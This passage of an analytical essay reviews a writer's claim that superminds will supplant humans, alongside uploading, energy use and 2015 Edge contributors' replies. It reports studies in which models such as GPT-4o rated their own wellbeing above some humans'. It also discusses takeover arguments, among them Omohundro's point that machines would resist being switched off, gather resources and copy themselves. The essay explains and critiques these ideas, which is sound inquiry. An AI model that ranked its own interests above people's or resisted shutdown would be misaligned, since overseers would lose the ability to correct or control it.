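Mazeika and colleagues estimated how utility grows with quantity, then calculated how much of one thing has the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. A less alarming result was that more capable models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

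These exchange rates vary with the setting in which a model makes its choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with five models and 50 outcomes, placing the choices in settings such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking hardly changed, but for the typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model most sensitive to the setting. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

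Models don't always act on their stated preferences either. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that most of the models tested said they trusted human experts more but relied on algorithms when they had to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments that tested whether models' preferences affected their effort by promising outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas, for success at an unrelated task. Results also depend on whether models are forced to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), many of the 24 models studied consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in realistic scenarios when they had the option.

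Even a stable preference in one of these models would be weak evidence about a supermind. The model's answers depend on its training data and methods, and a later system may be trained differently. A machine that could redesign itself might also discard its early preferences, as Rubin suspected. The experiments are better evidence that developers can give a system preferences they never intended.

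### Uploading and personal identity

Paul doesn't rely on the machines' goodwill. He advises people to join them by uploading, which would take three steps:

1. Scan the brain in enough detail to record whatever makes a person's memories and character.
2. Build a model of how all the recorded parts behave and affect one another.
3. Run the model on a computer, with a real or simulated body to supply its senses.

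Nobody knows how much detail an upload needs. A sceptical essay by Filiss in The Anarchist Library collects early estimates, including Moravec's forecast that a computer performing 10 trillion operations a second could support an upload and would be affordable by 2030. Graphics cards for video games passed that speed by 2017. If Moravec's estimate was right, the hardware arrived early, but uploading didn't follow. Paul also based his 2009 forecast on computing power, which now looks like the easier part of the problem.

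Scanning and modelling have advanced, though on a much smaller scale. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Other researchers used it to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain is more than a million times that volume and has about 86 billion neurons. Even a full map shows only which cells connect, not everything about how they behave. Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, and decades later they still lacked a simulation that reproduced all its behaviour. As of 2026 nobody has uploaded a mouse or a person.

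Even if uploading worked, it might only copy people. Suppose a scanner copies your mind to a computer without harming your brain. The computer now runs a mind that remembers your childhood and insists that it is you, but you are still in your own body, with a mind as obsolete as before. If the scan destroyed your brain, no original would be left to contradict the copy, but it is hard to see how killing you would move your mind into the computer.

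Moravec answers that a person is a pattern, not the material that carries it. "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved", he wrote, and "the rest is jelly". Living bodies do replace much of their material while the person stays the same. Filiss objects that the pattern changes too, and that someone can lose a thousand neurons and still be the same person. So an exactly preserved pattern can't be necessary for survival. Moravec must separately claim that it is sufficient, which is hard to accept given the unharmed person walking home.

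Gradual replacement seems to avoid the problem, because two complete minds never exist at once and so nobody is left behind. In one of Moravec's scenarios, a robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and simulation, and once the two feel identical, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. Paul's 2009 sequence of brain implants is a slower version. But Filiss points out that staying awake doesn't prove the self has moved. The new parts send the remaining brain the same signals as the old ones, so the patient would report that all was well even if the self was slowly dying. Asking the finished upload wouldn't settle the question either, because a good copy would give the same answer.

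Rubin doubts that much of the person would survive in any case, because a mind with perfect memory, new senses and a faster experience of time would soon have different abilities and interests. He compares the uploaded mind's link to the original person with an adult's link to a baby in an old photograph, whom the adult knows about only from other people. The comparison supports his doubt less than he intends, since most people believe they *were* that baby. They might not mind a similar change if it came slowly. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in 1984, arguing that strict identity isn't what matters in survival, and that enough continuity of memory and character can be about as good. Someone who agrees with Parfit has a reason to upload even if the result is a copy, though Paul's promise of getting "out of" a biological brain would still be misleading.

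### Whether an upload could compete

Paul offers uploading as a way for humans to avoid obsolescence, which would work only if uploads could keep up with other machines. At 1,000 times the speed of its original brain, an upload could do a month of continuous thinking in about 43 minutes, without sleep. But machines designed from scratch could run on the same fast hardware without having to imitate a brain. If a designed mind needed a tenth of the computing power for the same work, its owner could run ten of them for the price of one upload.

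Moravec anticipated this when he compared a human mind among such machines to someone in a heavy diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". Uploads would be tempted to buy better mental parts from the AIs and gradually replace their own until they were much like their competitors. He admitted that their old memories and interests might end up in "a dusty archive".

Paul thinks evolution designed humans badly, which makes uploading a doubtful escape from obsolescence. A faithful upload would keep the bad design, and although one that replaced enough of it might compete with the machines, it would be less clear who had escaped. Given the state of brain research in 2026, superminds seem likely to arrive before uploading works. People would then probably need the machines' help to join them, and Paul never shows that the machines would have the goodwill to give it.

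### The recovery of the biosphere

Paul ends with the hope that the biosphere could regain its "prehuman vitality" once high-level intelligence has left the billions of human bodies. Copying minds wouldn't bring this about. If the scans were harmless, eight billion uploads would join eight billion people who still needed food, homes and transport, and the burden on the planet would grow. Paul doesn't mention any of the three ways the bodies could disappear: scanning could destroy them, somebody could kill them, or people could stop having children and die naturally, which would take about a century.

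Machine minds need resources too. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If engineers could match that, which would be remarkable, eight billion uploaded minds would use about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times what data centres used in 2024. At a kilowatt each, they would use about 70,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the world's present electricity consumption.

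Land use gives Paul a better argument. Solar farms produce very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so even uploads using a kilowatt each would need only about 800,000 square kilometres of panels, an area the size of Turkey. Farming takes up nearly 50 million square kilometres. If human bodies disappeared, most of that farmland could return to forest and grassland, although the species people have wiped out would not come back.

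But nothing in the essay limits the number of machine minds to eight billion, and copying software is much faster than raising people. If the machines' demand for power doubled every year and they met it with solar panels, those 800,000 square kilometres would grow to more than the area of all today's farmland in six years. Paul's argument requires the machines to stop expanding and leave the land to other species. His point about slavery, that machines would have no use for human workers, gives them no reason to spare a forest.

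## How other contributors answered in 2015

### A count of the answers

Few contributors shared Paul's outlook, according to the most systematic count of the answers. Shumpei Kumon and Chiharu Hagi (2016), in *AIをどう見るか* ("How should we see AI?"), classified the views of 192 authors for NIRA, a Japanese research institute. They asked what kind of AI each author pictured, whether it would come about, whether its effects on society would be good, and what people should do about it. The authors outnumber the 186 answers Edge lists because some answers had two or three authors.

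Kumon and Hagi counted contributors who worked in several fields once for each field, for a total of 219. Of that total, 15% pictured AI beyond human level, 37% pictured human-level AI and 26% pictured AI that is good at specific tasks. About 56% thought AI would be realised, and 17% thought it would not. Optimists outnumbered pessimists 35% to 13%, but opinion on what to do was almost evenly split, with 34% favouring promoting AI and 31% favouring caution.

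The four answers together say more about any one author. These were the six most common combinations:

| AI pictured | Will it be realised? | View of its effects | Response | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 19 |
| Human-level | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 16 |
| Human-level | Yes | Neutral | Caution | 8 |
| Superhuman | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 6 |
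| Superhuman | Yes | Neutral | Caution | 5 |
| Human-level | Neutral | Neutral | Caution | 5 |

The fourth row lists six people, about 3% of the authors, beginning with Paul. The others are the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, the journalist Georg Diez, the writers Clifford Pickover and Kevin Kelly, and the astrophysicist John Mather. Optimism was common in 2015, but mostly among people who expected much less from AI than Paul did. Among those who pictured superhuman AI, the most common response was to favour caution, at 44%.

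The classification is rough. Kumon and Hagi did not check their readings with the authors, and when an essay didn't address a question, they inferred an answer from the rest of it. For Paul, they entered the same summary, about uploading and the recovery of the biosphere, under both the effects of AI and the proper response to it. But Paul doesn't ask anyone to promote AI, since he thinks it will arrive regardless. Mather fits the group even less well. He wrote on Edge, "I don't think we're all going to like the results", and said he didn't know who could keep the genie under control.

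### The contributor closest to Paul

Frank Tipler (2015), who appears in none of the six groups, wrote the essay most like Paul's, *AI's Will Save Us All*. He also expects machines to surpass people, tells readers not to fear them, and advises anyone who wants to compete to become a "human download", his term for an upload: "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em." Tipler, a mathematical physicist, also makes the kind of hardware forecast that Paul made in 2009 and dropped in 2015. He expects desktop computers to match the supercomputers of 2015 within twenty years, and hackers to have worked out by then how to program human-level intelligence.

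Paul expects superminds to take over the planet, while Tipler expects them to leave it and "never look back" because, unlike humans, they can live in space. In Tipler's account, people could stay on Earth in their own bodies until the Sun is about to destroy it, when they would have to upload or die. That is billions of years away, so almost nobody would face Paul's choice between uploading and obsolescence.

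Tipler thus gives a reason for machines to leave the forests alone, which Paul's hope for the biosphere lacks, but it isn't a very secure one. He also says that the AIs may take other planets apart, and Earth would be the nearest source of material for machines built here. He assures readers that the AIs will be peaceful because the psychologist Steven Pinker found that violence falls as technological civilisation advances, but Pinker was studying humans.

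Antony Garrett Lisi, another physicist, answered with "I, for One, Welcome Our Machine Overlords". Despite its title, his answer is further from Paul's, because he pictures machines running companies while humans enjoy cheaper goods and more leisure. Pickover (2015), in *We Will Become One*, shares Paul's first assumption and takes it to an extreme. He writes that if thought is a pattern of brain cells, moving assemblies of bicycle parts could reproduce it.

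The psychologist Susan Blackmore came close to Paul's claim that humanity is not in charge. In *What to Think About Machines That Think*, she argues that memes, the ideas and habits people copy from one another, took over human brains and redesigned them. She says a new replicator is now "busily taking over the digital machinery" in the same way. Paul gives a more ordinary reason, which is that the technology gets easier and too many people want it.

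### Whether machines will take over at all

Many contributors thought there was nothing to welcome or fear. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) said in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that when people see a machine perform a task, they credit it with the general competence a human would need to do it. A program could correctly label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy without knowing how a baby's parts fit together, and a collage of scrambled body parts might fool it. Chess programs beat every human but couldn't explain why a move was good. Brooks wrote that inferring from such systems that AI would conquer people or make them irrelevant was like seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives.

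These examples are now out of date. As of 2026, widely available AI systems can outline the baby, describe how its limbs are arranged and discuss a chess move in words. Brooks's distinction is still useful, but it was always a better argument against near-term forecasts than against Paul, who set no date.

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accepted more of Paul's case. He agreed that thinking is a physical process and that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but he doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because there would probably never be enough economic motivation. He argued that an AI that drives a car need not do everything a person does, just as inventing the car did not require duplicating the horse. Paul predicted that lots of people would want to create such minds, and his prediction has been more accurate so far, since several of the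 world's richest companies are now openly trying to build superhuman AI.

Pinker also thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers wouldn't build in safeguards, as they do with table saws and food processors. He expected plenty of time to learn from mistakes because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". Progress has since been fast, which weakens his argument about safeguards but doesn't make it worthless.

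The physicist Freeman Dyson answered Edge's question in three sentences. He did not believe that thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, he wrote, his thoughts about the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant. Paul's dilemma about superminds has nearly the same structure, except that Paul dismissed everyone's opinion rather than only his own.

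The contributors who knew computers best also disagreed with one another. MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published extracts from 32 of the essays, all by computer scientists and software engineers, about what AI would want and what would follow. Yudkowsky wrote one of the 32, and MIRI's advisers wrote three. The selection also includes Brooks and Bart Kosko. Kosko wrote that AI algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications and were unlikely to "wake up one day and take over the world". But the algorithms of a supermind running on a computer would also consist mainly of additions and multiplications, so this can't show that one is impossible.

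### What the machines would want

Several contributors discussed where machines would get their aims. Both sides of the most important disagreement accepted that intelligence and goals are separate. Pinker argued from this that a clever machine would have no reason to seize power. He thought people who expect otherwise are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of one species of primate.

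Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, drew the opposite lesson, that if intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply good ones either. Of two equally well-informed minds, one may prefer a galaxy of diverse and mostly happy beings and the other a galaxy of paperclips. He didn't expect machines to resent people, but he worried about developers who train an AI by showing it smiling humans as examples of good outcomes. The method would seem to work at first, because the AI would make people smile, but once the AI was powerful enough, it would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

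The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a reason why a machine might seek power even if it didn't value power for its own sake. In the extract MIRI chose, he says that most systems will achieve their goals better if they prevent people from turning them off, acquire more computing power and money, and copy themselves. A machine built only to make paperclips, for example, can't make them while it is switched off. This reasoning answers Pinker's argument well because it doesn't assume that machines have an alpha-male psychology. It doesn't show that every machine would act this way, and Omohundro thought careful design could prevent the harm.

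Other contributors were readier to say what the machines would be like:

- Joscha Bach expected them to start with the motives of the companies, governments and individuals that use them, according to MIRI's extract. If so, "what do they think about old-fashioned human minds?" is at first a question about their owners.
- Daniel Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, a computer scientist, predicted that they would be ambitious and hungry for power. He compared them to corporations and governments, which people designed to serve them but which developed goals of their own. These still serve people, imperfectly, and nobody fully controls them.
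- Dirk Helbing thought they should not learn ethics from humans at all, whose selfish principles had failed to prevent crime and war. He wanted to let them evolve "their own, superior ethics", and expected them to discover that cooperation and diversity are useful.
- Nicholas Humphrey (2015), in *The Colossus Is A BFG*, a psychologist, compared them to dogs, which people bred for thousands of years until dogs could read human minds better than any other animal can. The relationship benefits both sides, and humans keep the upper hand.

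Humphrey's comparison works for machines that are less capable than people. With Paul's superminds, humans would be in the dogs' position. They might live comfortably, but like dogs, they would not choose their breeders.

Helbing's hope also fits badly with Paul's account. Cooperation is useful when the other party has something to offer, and Paul says humans will be too inept even to exploit. Wissner-Gross, one of the other five in Paul's NIRA group, based part of a similar hope on goals that machines could achieve only with human help. But his second argument doesn't depend on human ability. A machine can't be sure that it will always be the most intelligent, so it might treat humans well to make it more likely that anything more intelligent will treat it well. He noted that supporters of animal rights reason in this way. However, most people still eat animals, so this may not be a strong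 motive.

Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin, who study psychology and organisational behaviour, came closest to addressing Paul's title. They suggested that machines might develop selves if they had to compete and cooperate for resources, and that having a self makes empathy possible. Machines with selves might therefore spare a less intelligent species whose members also have selves. But machines could read one another's minds directly and merge into a collective self, and Tracy and Laurin doubted that we could expect more empathy from machines than from many humans.

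### Whether the new replaces the old

Paul took the turnover of species as his model for the future, while Scott Draves, a software engineer and artist, looked to the first appearance of complex cells, multicellular organisms and brains. In those cases, he says in MIRI's extract, "the old system stayed on" and the new one worked with it. He therefore expected a symbiosis between people and computers and, like Paul, welcomed an explosion of thinking and awareness.

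Both are right about evolution, but at different levels. Bacteria still thrive billions of years after complex cells appeared, even though almost every species that ever lived is extinct. Draves's examples therefore make it likely that some simpler kind of mind will survive, but they give little reason to expect that any one species will. The ancestors of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, were free-living bacteria. They survived by moving into other cells and losing their independence, which is more like uploading than carrying on as before.

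The cosmologist Martin Rees (2015) agreed with Paul about the long-term outcome, as the title of his essay, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, shows. He thought contributors disagreed mainly about how fast AI was developing, not about its direction. However, 17% in the NIRA count thought AI would not be realised, which suggests that the disagreement went further. Although Rees expected biological minds to decline in the long term, he still saw a case for guidelines to promote "responsible innovation" in AI.

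Two other contributors started from the same facts as Paul. In *AI is I*, the astronomer Dimitar Sasselov (2015) called the hope of preserving our identity wishful and contrary to "the realities of our planetary existence". This closely resembles Paul's complaint about static conservation. In *Evolving AI*, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman (2015) wrote that humans, like all species, will go extinct, but that he would bet "long odds" against AI as the cause. He recommended treating AI as people treat rattlesnakes and viruses, with prudence and without alarm.

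### Whether people can shape the outcome

The contributors most concerned about the risks of AI agreed with Paul that machines could well surpass people. They differed from him mainly in treating the machines' goals as something people could still shape, a question he never raises. They weren't defending human supremacy. Yudkowsky didn't think silicon-based intelligence should "forever be the slave of carbon-based intelligence", and his idea of a good outcome was a civilisation of many strange minds. He could accept much of what Paul says about replacement, but he thought humanity would not get a worthwhile successor by default.

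The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) wrote in *A Difficult Topic* that superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He thought the outcome depended mainly on how hard such machines are to control, but that human preparation would have "some effect on the odds". Even this limited claim is enough to refute Paul's dilemma. Bostrom wanted more research on how to transfer human values to software.

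Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described on Edge how a machine might infer what people value by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee each morning would learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want any itself. The machine would begin very uncertain about human values and would avoid risks, so it would ask before doing anything serious. Russell admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes their values hard to infer from their behaviour. Still, he saw reasons for optimism, including the huge record of human actions and attitudes that machines could study and the commercial value of robots that understand what their owners want.

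Thomas Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, concentrated on limiting what machines can do. He argued that runaway self-improvement couldn't happen by accident, because a system would have to go through four steps again and again:

1. It runs experiments on the world, since reasoning alone seldom extends scientific knowledge.
2. From these it discovers simplifying structures, which offer shortcuts through problems that would otherwise need too much computing.
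3. It designs new algorithms and devices that use the shortcuts.
4. It gives these "offspring" the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered only the fourth step dangerous. He thought engineers could easily limit the resources a new system may use, as they do whenever they test one. He wrote in 2015 that virtually no AI systems were designing new algorithms. By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so the fourth step now matters much more.

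His remedy works only where people apply it, and he admitted that laws against the third step would be hard to enforce. Other contributors explained why developers might not hold back. In *In Our Own Image*, the neuroscientist Kate Jeffery (2015) predicted that people would remove the ethical limits on their machines to gain an advantage over others. Bach expected every large company and government to feel that it must build generally intelligent machines or risk extinction. Such competition supports Paul's inevitability claim better than his story about the aeroplane in the garage does, because it gives even reluctant developers a reason to continue.

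Jaan Tallinn (2015), one of the engineers who built Skype, thought such pressures could be managed. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, he pointed to treaties and protocols that had steered research on recombinant DNA and synthetic viruses. He also cited LA-602, a Manhattan Project report on whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. He dated it to six months before the first nuclear test, but the report is from August 1946, more than a year after the test. Physicists had worked on the question before the test, so the error doesn't undermine his point.

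Some of these authors later wanted more than research. In 2023 Russell and Tallinn signed an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was too little and called for an indefinite worldwide halt that governments would have to enforce. Paul would presumably consider such a halt futile.
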